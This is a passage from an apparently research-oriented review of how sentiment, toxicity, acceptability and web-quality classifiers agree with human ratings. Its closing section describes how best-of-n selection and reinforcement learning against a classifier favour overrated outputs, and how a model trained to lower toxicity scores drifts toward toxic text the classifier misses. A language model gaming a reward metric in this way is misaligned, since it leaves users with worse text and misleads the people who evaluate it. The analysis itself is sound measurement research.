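Suppose raters give 80 of 100 rewrites a 5 and the other 20 a 1. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 1,600 have one text from each group, and the rest are ties. A label that matches the raters perfectly has the same ties, so τ = 1,600/1,600 = 1. Now suppose a confidence score also puts all 80 good rewrites above all 20 bad ones, but gives every text a slightly different number. N₁, the number of pairs not tied on the score, is now 4,950, so τ = 1,600/√(4,950 × 1,600), or about 0.57. The correlation is lower only because the score orders texts that the raters considered equal.

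The human ratings in this study seem to have been close to this two-valued case. Pearson correlation and Kendall's tau-b are identical when both sets of scores have only two values, and they are nearly identical for the classifier's label (0.51 and 0.48 in English). A low tau-b is therefore weak evidence against confidence scores. Pearson correlation doesn't penalise extra distinctions in this way, and by that measure confidence is about as good as the label in English and slightly better in the other rows. Confidence adds little information beyond the label about how strongly a rewrite expresses the style.

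Ties can't explain the gap between the classifier and GPT-4, because GPT-4 still reached 0.89 and 0.77 on English sentiment when limited to yes-or-no answers, which are as coarse as the classifier's labels.

Some of GPT-4's advantage may come from its prompt, which contained the task, the original sentence and the rewrite, while the classifier's label depends on the rewrite alone. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the rewrite's style distribution has moved from the original's, had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with human ratings on English sentiment, compared with 0.51 for the label. But access to the original doesn't always help, since Earth Mover's Distance reached only 0.27, apparently without the correction for direction.

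A language model judge does not always give good results. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had a Pearson correlation on English sentiment of 0.16 using a five-point scale and 0.49 using yes-or-no answers.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, tested a larger judge, Llama 3 70B, on several existing datasets. On Mir and colleagues' Yelp rewrites, its style ratings correlated at 0.46 with the human ratings, lower than the 0.54 to 0.56 that Mir and colleagues got from small classifiers and the Earth Mover's Distance. The comparison is not exact, because Mir and colleagues averaged over three systems, but it suggests that a classifier designed for one kind of text can match a much larger general-purpose judge on that text. On the other five datasets, the judge's correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.63.

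Pauli and colleagues also showed how much a metric's correlation with human ratings depends on the texts tested. They mainly studied content preservation, which researchers often measure by the similarity between the original text and its rewrite. On outputs of real systems, the similarity metric BERTScore had an average correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for Llama 3 70B.

The researchers then built a test set of 500 rewrites. For each original, one rewrite changed the style a lot but kept the content, and the other kept most of the wording but introduced an error. For a headline about the presidents of China and Brazil having lunch, the second rewrite had the Brazilian first lady at the lunch instead. On this set, BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.11 and Llama's rose to 0.82.

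This is likely because rewrites by ordinary systems tend to keep the content when they keep the wording, so a metric can do well by measuring only the wording. Similarly, if nearly all the rated texts use plainly positive or negative words to express sentiment, a sentiment classifier can correlate highly with readers' ratings even if it can't correctly classify "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong".

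### Toxicity scores before and after detoxification

The most detailed comparison of toxicity scores with human ratings dates from 2021. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried to make its output less toxic in three ways:

- They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05 and kept only 22% of the data.
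- They filtered the output with a separate BERT classifier. The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped when one scored below 0.01. If none did, they kept the lowest-scoring one.
- They steered the model's internal activations away from toxic text while it was writing, using a method called PPLM.

For the automatic evaluation, the model generated 25 continuations for each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Without intervention, this happened for 87% of the toxic prompts and 44% of the non-toxic ones. All three methods together reduced these figures to 8% and 1%.

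Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model. High toxicity scores were rare after detoxification, so they included more high-scoring texts and later weighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three raters saw each continuation with its prompt and labelled it very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. The researchers dropped the "not sure" labels, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average.

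Versions of the model with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings too, so detoxification worked by both measures.

The agreement did not hold for texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. Raters considered far fewer of them toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger interventions. After strong detoxification, most of these texts were false positives. The size of the gap is uncertain for the strongest combination of interventions, because only three texts in its sample scored above 0.75.

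This can happen even if the classifier is exactly as accurate as before. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, 91% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, only 31% of the flagged texts are toxic, because harmless texts now outnumber toxic ones by far more. The average score still falls, but most of the remaining high scores are mistakes. Reducing the score further might then remove only harmless text, which is why Welbl and colleagues doubted that more optimisation against these metrics would help.

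### Identity terms, dialect and cut-off words

The remaining false positives disproportionately contained words such as "gay" and "muslim". The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations by the original model, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest filtering of the training data, the share of high-scoring continuations containing "gay" rose to 30.2%, and the share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

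A text that contains the word "gay" can be toxic, so these percentages are not error rates. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The rise to 30.2% does show that filtering removed other high-scoring text much more effectively than it removed text with this word.

The filter passed the classifier's errors on to the language model, because removing harmless documents about a group leaves the model with fewer examples of how people write about that group. The model became worse at predicting all kinds of text after filtering, but it worsened more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, and more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans. It also worsened more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what the study calls White-aligned English.

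Welbl and colleagues also used these two groups of tweets as prompts. For the original model, at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the others. But when people rated 100 continuations for each group, average toxicity was almost the same, at 0.11 and 0.10. They took this as a sign that automatic scores alone can mislead.

These two pairs of numbers measure different things, however. The first pair gives the chance of at least one high score in 25 continuations, which magnifies small differences in the chance for each continuation. If every continuation had the same independent chance f of a high score, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − f)²⁵. Under this simple model, f is about 5.0% for the 72% result and about 3.5% for the 59% result, a difference of only 1.5 percentage points.

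The human ratings are too imprecise to confirm or rule out such a difference. Their standard errors are 0.04 and 0.02, so the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.10. People found no large difference, but this doesn't show that Perspective was wrong about these continuations. The raters may have had biases of their own, because their instructions did not mention dialect.

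Another problem was that the benchmark's standard procedure generated exactly 20 tokens, even if the last word was incomplete. A toxicity classifier can mistake such a fragment for an insult. For example, "assistant" becomes a swear word if the text stops after its first three letters.

Continuations of 20 tokens are often too short for people to judge. For the human study, Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and cut each text at the end of its last complete sentence. Human and automatic ratings tended to agree more on longer continuations, and agreement was especially low for toxic prompts with continuations of fewer than 50 words. Repeating the automatic evaluation on these longer texts didn't change the overall pattern, but some figures changed considerably. For the model whose training data was filtered at a toxicity threshold of 0.1, the share of non-toxic prompts with at least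 one high-scoring continuation fell from 20% to 6%.

### When the classifier changes

A comparison with human ratings applies only to the version of the classifier that produced the scores. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored 37 language models from the HELM benchmark with a different version of the classifier. This changed the models' ranking on both of HELM's toxicity measures: the share of toxic outputs and the average of the highest score for each prompt.

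Updates to Perspective can also affect comparisons with published figures. Welbl and colleagues compared their own results with GPT-2 results copied from the 2020 paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts. Without a prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one text with a high toxicity score in 33% of cases, compared with 16% for their original model. They attribute the difference to the training data, since 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents scored as toxic and only 0.6% of theirs did. That is plausible, but if Jigsaw updated the classifier between the two measurements, the update could account for part of the gap. The human ratings are also tied to one version. They show how well the 2021 version of Perspective agreed with people, but are weak evidence about later versions.

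### Four classifiers on the same outputs

When no human ratings are available, researchers can check whether different classifiers agree. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer prompts from four safety benchmarks, each with its own classifier. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open models with about 7 billion parameters each, all old by 2026. All four classifiers then labelled every answer.

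The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of texts on which two classifiers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags a text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Four classifiers form six pairs, giving 24 comparisons across the four benchmarks. Kappa was below 0.05 in 15 comparisons and below 0.20 in 22, and the other two had values of 0.384 and 0.331. Gugg and colleagues conclude that there is very little consensus about what counts as harmful.

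One reply is that these classifiers were designed to measure different things. Perspective checks for rude or disrespectful language, and ToxiGenRoBERTa checks for hate speech. The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, checks whether an answer does what the request asked for. The fourth, a Longformer model, checks whether the language model refused to answer. Polite instructions for making a weapon are harmful but not rude, so HarmBench's classifier should flag them and Perspective should not.

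The results partly support this reply. The two pairs with the highest kappas, Perspective with ToxiGenRoBERTa and HarmBench's classifier with the Longformer, each combine classifiers with related purposes. Gugg and colleagues suggest that shared training data or similar architectures explain these values, but a shared purpose explains them at least as well. Even so, kappa for Perspective and ToxiGenRoBERTa was 0.331 on answers to RealToxicityPrompts but only 0.080 on answers to the hate-speech benchmark.

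Rare positives also lower kappa. Suppose two classifiers each catch 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. These rates are the same in every row below, but kappa falls sharply as harmful texts become rarer.

| Harmful texts | Texts flagged by each classifier | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 0.63 |
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.22 |
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.06 |

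Harmful answers were rare in much of this study. In the original hate-speech test, the benchmark's own classifier flagged no more than 1.5% of the answers to hateful prompts from any of the five models. When harmful answers are this rare, even two fairly accurate classifiers can have a kappa of 0.080.

A large difference in how often two classifiers flag texts also limits kappa. If one flags 50% of texts and the other flags 1%, kappa can't exceed 0.02, even if the first also flags every text that the second does. This probably explains many of the values near zero, such as 0.006 for Perspective and HarmBench's classifier on HarmBench. HarmBench's classifier flagged 89% of Mistral 7B's answers as complying with the harmful requests, and Perspective probably flagged far fewer as rude.

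When kappas are low, a claim such as "2% of outputs are harmful" means little without the name of the classifier, even though low kappas don't show that the classifiers are inaccurate. In the second row of the table, each classifier flags only about a quarter of the texts that the other flags, so the choice of classifier largely determines which texts a researcher would remove.

### Rewording the input

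Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to fit finance, social media, chemical engineering or sports, while keeping harmful prompts just as harmful. Another language model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave the harmful rewrites average scores of 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5 for overall quality.

Perspective flagged fewer answers to the rewritten prompts in all four domains. For toxic prompts rewritten for finance, the share of flagged answers fell from 5.9% to 0.9% for Mistral 7B and from 3.2% to zero for GPT-3.5. Gugg and colleagues infer that classifiers often miss harm when the text uses specialist vocabulary.

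The experiment can't separate a change in Perspective's accuracy from a change in the text, because the language models wrote new answers to the new prompts and nobody rated those answers by hand. A rude remark about a person may provoke a ruder continuation than the same remark in the language of finance, in which case Perspective would be right to flag fewer answers to the finance prompts.

When the HarmBench requests were moved to the finance domain, the classifier labelled 15% of Mistral's answers harmful, down from 89%. Vocabulary alone seems unlikely to have made the classifier miss so many harmful answers, so Mistral probably also answered differently.

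The same doubt applies to the finding that the models scored as more harmful on most benchmarks when they had to summarise the prompts instead of responding to them. The classifier flagged 1.5% of GPT-3.5's responses to hateful statements, but 29% of its summaries of them. The instructions asked for a summary that captured the core of the input "without adding, omitting or rephrasing", so a faithful summary of a hateful statement would often repeat the hate, and the classifier may have been right to flag it.

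To isolate the classifier, researchers could reword a fixed set of outputs and ask people to label both versions. If the score changed but the human labels did not, the classifier would be in error.

### Averages, single texts and differences between systems

Average classifier scores and average human ratings agreed well in Welbl and colleagues' study, but agreement on single texts was much weaker. The table shows the Spearman correlation between classifier scores and average human ratings for individual continuations, next to the automatic result for each version of the model.

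| Version of the model | Non-toxic prompts with at least one high score | Correlation, Perspective | Correlation, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 5% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 1% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Steering | 25% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Both filters and steering | 1% | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Disagreement among the raters explains some of this. They found it hard to rate sarcasm, quotations of toxic remarks and rudeness towards hateful groups, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.49 (1 is perfect). If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.49/(1 + 2 × 0.49), or 0.74. Even a perfect classifier could then reach a correlation of only about √0.74, or 0.86, which is still far above 0.17.

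BERT agreed with people better than Perspective did in most versions, possibly because Welbl and colleagues trained it on the share of annotators who called each comment toxic. That share gives more information about the degree of toxicity than a binary label would.

Agreement was often even weaker among texts with similar scores. For the original model's continuations of non-toxic prompts, Perspective's correlation with human ratings was 0.28 for scores below 0.25 and between −0.11 and 0 in the three higher bands. For toxic prompts, it stayed between 0.32 and 0.65. Each band had few texts, and correlations usually fall when the range of scores is narrow, so the exact values are unreliable. But they fit the earlier argument that a classifier can separate two classes without ranking the texts within each class.

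Average classifier scores can agree with average human ratings even when scores for single texts agree poorly, because random errors cancel out. If a classifier's score for a text is typically off by 0.3 in either direction, the average over 300 texts is typically off by about 0.02 (0.3/√300). That is accurate enough to detect the large effects of detoxification.

Classifier errors that consistently go in one direction do not cancel out, and if their rates differ between two systems, they can reverse the systems' ranking. Suppose 2% of one system's texts and 3% of another's are toxic, and the classifier catches all of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the first system's non-toxic texts, perhaps because that system writes more often about gay people, but only 1% of the second's. The measured rates are then 4.9% and 4.0%, so the first system looks more toxic although it is less so. Scoring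 more texts would make these rates more precise but would not correct the ranking. That requires human labels for texts from both systems.

A metric that correlates well with human ratings of single texts may still rank systems incorrectly. On a dataset of formal and informal rewrites, Pauli and colleagues' own metric for content preservation had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for Llama 3 70B. But their metric was the only one tested that ranked the systems in exactly the same order as the raters did. On another dataset, only Llama matched the raters' order. Each dataset contained few systems, so these matches may be partly due to chance.

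The hardest comparison is between two texts that the same model wrote for the same prompt. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) tested whether automatic methods could tell which of two texts better matched a reference text's style. In the most difficult version, one language model wrote both texts for the same request but saw the reference for only one. One method's accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely better than guessing. Good agreement on averages is weak evidence that a classifier can make the comparisons that best-of-n selection and preference pairs require.

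## Classifiers of text quality and grammatical acceptability

Text quality has no agreed definition, whereas annotators of toxicity at least start from a written one, even if they disagree about which comments are toxic. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave Wikipedia as an example of "high-quality" text but never explained what the term meant. Developers therefore have to train quality classifiers on a stand-in, such as linguists' judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical, resemblance to a trusted collection of texts, a language model's ratings, or the changes that editors make to a draft.

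### Acceptability as a measure of fluency

Many fluency scores come from classifiers trained on CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the corpus, which contains 10,657 English sentences from linguistics textbooks and papers. Linguists make up these sentences to show what English grammar allows, and they mark the ones that native speakers would reject. The classifier learns to predict that mark. About 70% of the sentences are labeled acceptable. For example, "The gardener planted roses in the garden" counts as acceptable, but "many evidence was provided" does not.

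Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that break only a rule taught at school, such as the ban on ending with a preposition. They also left out sentences that seem odd only to someone who knows how the world works ("Bill fell off the ladder in an hour") and sentences with impossible words such as "arrivable". A high score therefore means a native speaker would probably find the sentence well formed. The labels don't cover truth, clarity or style.

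Researchers began using these classifiers because perplexity, the older measure of fluency, was poor. Perplexity is low when a language model assigns a text a high probability. It has no upper limit, and unnatural sentences made of common words often score well on it. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020) surveyed 23 papers on style transfer and found that only 10 measured fluency, 9 of them with perplexity. The paper replaced perplexity with the share of outputs that a CoLA-trained RoBERTa model labels acceptable.

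Work on detoxifying English text did the same, according to *SynthDetoxM* (2025). Many other languages had no equivalent of CoLA, so researchers working in those languages used ChrF, which counts the character sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. But *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared nine languages and found that ChrF had almost no correlation with human fluency ratings in five of them, including English.

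### Long, informal and unfinished text

CoLA consists of single sentences, so researchers usually have to split a paragraph to score it. Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, score each sentence and average the results. An average can hide a garbled sentence. If one sentence scores 0.05 and nine others score 0.98, the paragraph still gets 0.89. A classifier that receives one sentence at a time also can't detect when one sentence repeats another, so Zhu and Bhat measure repetition and sentence order separately.

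CoLA labels some informal English "acceptable", such as "I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl". But Warstadt and colleagues replaced every word outside the 100,000 most common in a large British corpus, so the dataset contains very little new slang and few misspellings. A classifier trained on it is therefore unreliable at scoring typical tweets.

Fragments are probably the worst case. Warstadt and colleagues turned every fragment into a full sentence, for example by extending "The Bill's book" to "The Bill's book has a red cover". Headlines, bullet points and continuations that stop at a token limit therefore resemble none of the acceptable examples. They may be closest to the unacceptable sentences with a word missing. Such text can score low just because it isn't a complete sentence, even if readers would find it fluent.

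### Agreement with human judgements of fluency

Five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 sentences from CoLA, and their majority verdict contradicted the CoLA label on 13% of them. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of this disagreement to errors in scanning the original publications, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect.

The most direct test on machine-written sentences is in Russian. *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers on linguists' examples, then tested them on other examples from linguists and on crowd-labelled sentences produced by translation and paraphrasing systems. It reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. A classifier that calls everything acceptable gets 0, however common acceptable sentences are.

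| | Linguists' sentences | Machine-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier (ruRoBERTa) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Multilingual classifier (XLM-R) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| People | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The best classifier did no worse on machine-written sentences, but people did better on them, so the gap between the classifier and people grew. One likely reason is that the machines made mistakes that linguists don't invent. About 37% of the unacceptable machine-written sentences were nonsense, pointless repetition or botched translation, such as "Luke stops luck from doing this". The training data had no examples of this category.

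The English evidence is less direct. Zhu and Bhat's metric had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human grammar ratings for 2,086 machine-written news summaries. The metric combines a CoLA-trained BERT model with word probabilities and measures of repetition, focus and order, so this figure doesn't show how well the BERT model would do alone. Perplexity is not a strong alternative, since Mukherjee and colleagues found only limited correlations between GPT-2's perplexity and human fluency ratings. GPT-4's ratings did relatively well on their sentiment tasks.

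Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) compared many detoxification systems in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* and found that automatic metrics tended to be less reliable for the better systems. This is expected for acceptability, because a two-class score ranks texts poorly once nearly all of them fall in the same class. A CoLA model can help catch ungrammatical output from a current language model, but it is poorly suited to choosing the more readable of two grammatical sentences.

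### Three filters for web pages

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, many of them junk, and often use a classifier to decide which pages to keep. The classifier's score is commonly called "quality", but what it measures depends on the classifier's own training examples.

| Filter | Examples of high quality | Examples of low quality | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
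| GPT-3 filter (replica) | Wikipedia, books, pages linked from Reddit | Random web pages | The wording is more typical of those sources than of the web |
| DCLM fastText filter | Forum explanations and instruction data | Ordinary web pages | The page resembles an answer to a question |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Pages that a language model rated highly | Pages that it rated poorly | The language model would probably call the page educational |

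Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description as a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weights for the words and short word sequences in a text. They trained it on 240 million words from Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText (a copy of GPT-2's dataset of popular Reddit links), and on as many words from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The filter told the two groups apart with 91.7% accuracy. Nobody had judged the documents, and the labels reflected only their sources, so an excellent essay in the Common Crawl sample counted as low quality.

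DCLM is a public dataset of filtered web text. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), its filter takes its high-quality examples from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes, a set of synthetic training data for AI assistants. The filter uses fastText, a classifier light enough to run on web-scale data. Because OpenHermes is synthetic, the filter learned to treat an AI assistant's style as a sign of quality. *MiniCPM4* (2025) also lists textbook-style passages written by language models among the high-quality examples for its fastText filter. Such filters may well overrate machine-written text, though the choice of examples alone doesn't prove it.

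FineWeb-Edu uses ratings from a language model instead of a reference collection. Llama 3 70B rated web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and an encoder with 110 million parameters was trained to predict the ratings. Pages that score at least 3 are usually kept. The encoder accepts at most 512 tokens, so a single pass covers only part of a long document.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much this score depends on presentation. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the documents went from a score of 2 or lower to a passing score (the paper's abstract gives 7%). Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, by 0.43 and 0.41. The rewrites also scored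 higher on average in all 26 subject areas.

The rewritten documents were both in Wikipedia's style and written by a machine. Without a control, such as a machine rewrite in a casual style, the experiment can't show which change raised the scores. Qwen may also have added or dropped information in some documents.

Part of the problem is the ratings that the classifier imitates. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 documents using the same instructions as the language model, and the human ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. They chose documents whose classifier score changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for typical web pages.

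### Whose writing scores higher

Gururangan and colleagues applied their replica of the GPT-3 filter to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers cover similar subjects everywhere, and each can be linked to census data by its ZIP code.

The first analysis used regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. A piece entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

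Across 968 schools, newspapers scored higher on average if the school was larger or in a more urban area, or if the area had more expensive homes or more adults with university degrees. Each effect was small. The average score rose by one point for every 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, or for every doubling of home values. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. The effects still add up across a whole dataset, because the filter consistently removes slightly more text from poorer and more rural places.

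These differences would be less worrying if the score also tracked some recognised standard of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues tried three:

- **Factual reliability.** They scored 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no significant difference (p = 0.085). With samples this large, any difference that the test missed is probably small.
- **Essay grades.** For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' grade was 0.12. The question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than those on the baseline question.
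- **Literary prizes.** Among Pulitzer winners, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction. They even scored lower than fan fiction.

The school newspapers are not a random sample, since they all used the same website template, and a filter with different reference texts would have different biases. But any classifier trained to recognise a collection of texts also learns their subjects, their length and their authors' habits.

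### Why a crude filter still improves models

These filters do improve the models trained on the pages they select. Nait Saada and colleagues investigated why in a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*.

The usual explanation is that the filter finds web pages that resemble the reference texts. The formula suggests something else. If p_ref(x) is the probability of document x in the reference collection and p_web(x) its probability on the web, an ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of both gives the score

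s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)).

The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose one kind of document has a frequency of 8 per million in the reference collection and 4 per million on the web, and another has frequencies of 2 and 0.2 per million. Their scores are 0.67 and 0.91. The second kind scores higher, although it is four times rarer in the reference collection, because it is 20 times rarer on the web. A document can therefore score high because it is unlike the average web page.

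Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web pages filtered with varying strictness, using several reference collections. They measured accuracy mainly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Stricter filters generally improved accuracy. But for every collection except ARC-Easy itself, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the reference texts than milder filters did. For two of the collections, the models were worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

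In another experiment, the researchers built a new, much larger reference collection from the 20% of web pages most similar to OpenOrca, a collection of instruction data. A model trained directly on this new collection reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second filter to recognise the new collection, and a model trained on the top 1% of the pages it selected reached 53.8%. So the filtered pages were better training data than the reference collection itself. But that collection was already filtered web text, so the result might not hold for a large library of carefully chosen writing.

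Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. They argue that if one set of texts is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should do better than one trained on the dirty set, even on the dirty texts, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they used the filter's score to separate clean from dirty. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject matter. Their definition of quality concerns what helps a model learn, so a text could fail the test and still be enjoyable to read.

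### Writing-quality models and machine style

Models of writing quality measure something closer to what readers usually mean by "quality". *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on edits, assuming that an edited passage is better than its draft. The models reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark of writing quality, and a study with nine professional writers supported their scores. The paper also used the models to improve machine-written text, but describes the results as far below expert quality.

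A classifier trained on pairs of drafts and edited versions could be biased towards machine style or against it. If language models wrote the drafts and humans edited them, the classifier learns to give lower scores to the habits that editors remove. Most preference data lack this contrast between machine and human writing because both texts in a pair come from language models.

The available tests cover related systems, mainly general reward models and language models acting as judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied five features common in machine-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. Reward models can favour such surface features over the substance that people value, so the study varied each feature in isolation and compared the models' preferences with people's.

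Language models used as judges often prefer machine-written text to human-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same product. The models picked the machine-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. The reanalysis detected no extra preference for a model's own text, so the models seem to share a general preference for machine-written text. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found a similar preference in judgements of summaries, and it was stronger when the human and machine summaries had fewer words in common.

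*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that in blind comparisons of literary passages, language models chose the machine-written one 49.5% of the time. The figure fell to 41.0% when the passages were correctly labeled as human or AI, and rose to 60.6% when the labels were swapped, so the labels affected the models' choices more than the prose did.

A reward model can also score one language model's style higher than another's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how typical a text is of a given model by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under a panel of others. Typicality accounted for only about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, but between 4% and 16% for individual models. For the most affected models, the correlation would be about 0.4, which could matter when comparing two systems of similar quality.

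None of this shows how a writing-quality model trained on edits would score machine prose. A researcher using one to compare human and machine writing would need to test it on pairs of human and machine texts that readers consider equally good.

### One false paragraph and three scores

Consider this paragraph:

"The Moon makes its own light through slow chemical reactions in its crust. These reactions speed up as the Moon nears Earth, which is why a full moon looks brighter than a crescent. Astronomers first measured the effect in 1887."

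The passage is grammatical, but every sentence in it is false. The table compares it with four variations. The scores are illustrative and do not come from running real classifiers.

| Version | Acceptability (0 to 1) | Educational value (0 to 5) | Writing quality (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false paragraph | 0.98 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Correct facts, same style | 0.98 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Correct facts, grammatical errors ("The Moon reflect") | 0.30 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
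| Correct facts, as a text message to a friend | 0.55 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| False facts, rewritten by a good editor | 0.97 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

An acceptability model should give the first two versions the same score, because "The Moon makes its own light" is as grammatical as "The Moon reflects the Sun's light". By design, CoLA excludes sentences whose only fault takes knowledge of the world to detect.

The educational score responds to a scientific subject and an explanatory tone, which the false paragraph has and the text message lacks. Llama 3 70B may have detected glaring errors when it rated the training pages, but a small encoder trained on those ratings would be poor at checking facts about the Moon. The writing-quality score is highest for the edited falsehood because an editor can improve the rhythm and cut the clichés without correcting the astronomy.

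The false paragraph still ranks above the accurate text message when the scores are combined. If each score is divided by its maximum, the paragraph averages 0.72 and the message 0.44. A researcher would need to check the facts separately to detect the falsehood.

### Filtering data and judging outputs

A score this crude can still be good enough to filter training data. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 web pages are useful, and a filter keeps 60 of those and 90 of the other 900. The useful share rises from 10% to 40%, although most of the kept pages are still useless. A developer can test whether filtering helps by training one model on filtered pages and another on the same amount of unfiltered text, then comparing them. If the model trained on filtered pages is better, the filter is useful for this purpose regardless of what its score measures.

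A benchmark of school science questions can't show whether the filter removed most of the poetry, or whether the resulting model is worse at understanding people from rural areas, so developers have to test for those effects separately.

Such a comparison cannot make the score of a single output reliable. If a researcher calls a generated paragraph high quality because it passed the filter above, the claim is more likely to be false than true, assuming the same mix of texts. Errors on individual texts also don't average out when the score is used to choose or reward one text.

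In best-of-n selection and preference pairs, much of what a web filter detects, such as the subject, is the same for every candidate. When Gururangan and colleagues similarly held the question constant for exam essays, those with high grades scored only about 7.5 points above those with low grades, whereas the question about advertisements added 67 points. Candidates can still differ in style, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewrites show that a change of style can raise the score without adding information. A language model trained on such a score could learn to make the same change.

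## What happens when a language model is trained to raise a classifier's score

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores 999 of every 1,000 language model outputs correctly. The remaining one is a jumble of cheerful words that readers find worthless, but the classifier scores it higher than anything else. If a researcher uses the classifier only to evaluate the model, this mistake raises the average score by at most 0.001. If the researcher has the model write 1,000 texts and keeps the highest-scoring one, the text kept is a jumble 63% of the time, because that is how often 1,000 texts include at least one.

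Selecting outputs by score favours overrated texts, so the classifier's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on selected ones. If a fraction ε of ordinary outputs is badly overrated, their share of the outputs chosen by best-of-n selection can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is 1.6% for 16 candidates and more than 99.9% for 10,000. Reinforcement learning can concentrate on rare texts even more strongly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL weight β of 0.1, the ideal policy can multiply the ratio of two texts' probabilities by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

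A model trained instead to lower its toxicity score moves towards toxic texts that the classifier misses. Meanwhile, a growing share of the texts that still score high are false positives, as in Welbl and colleagues' detoxification study.

### Score as quality plus error

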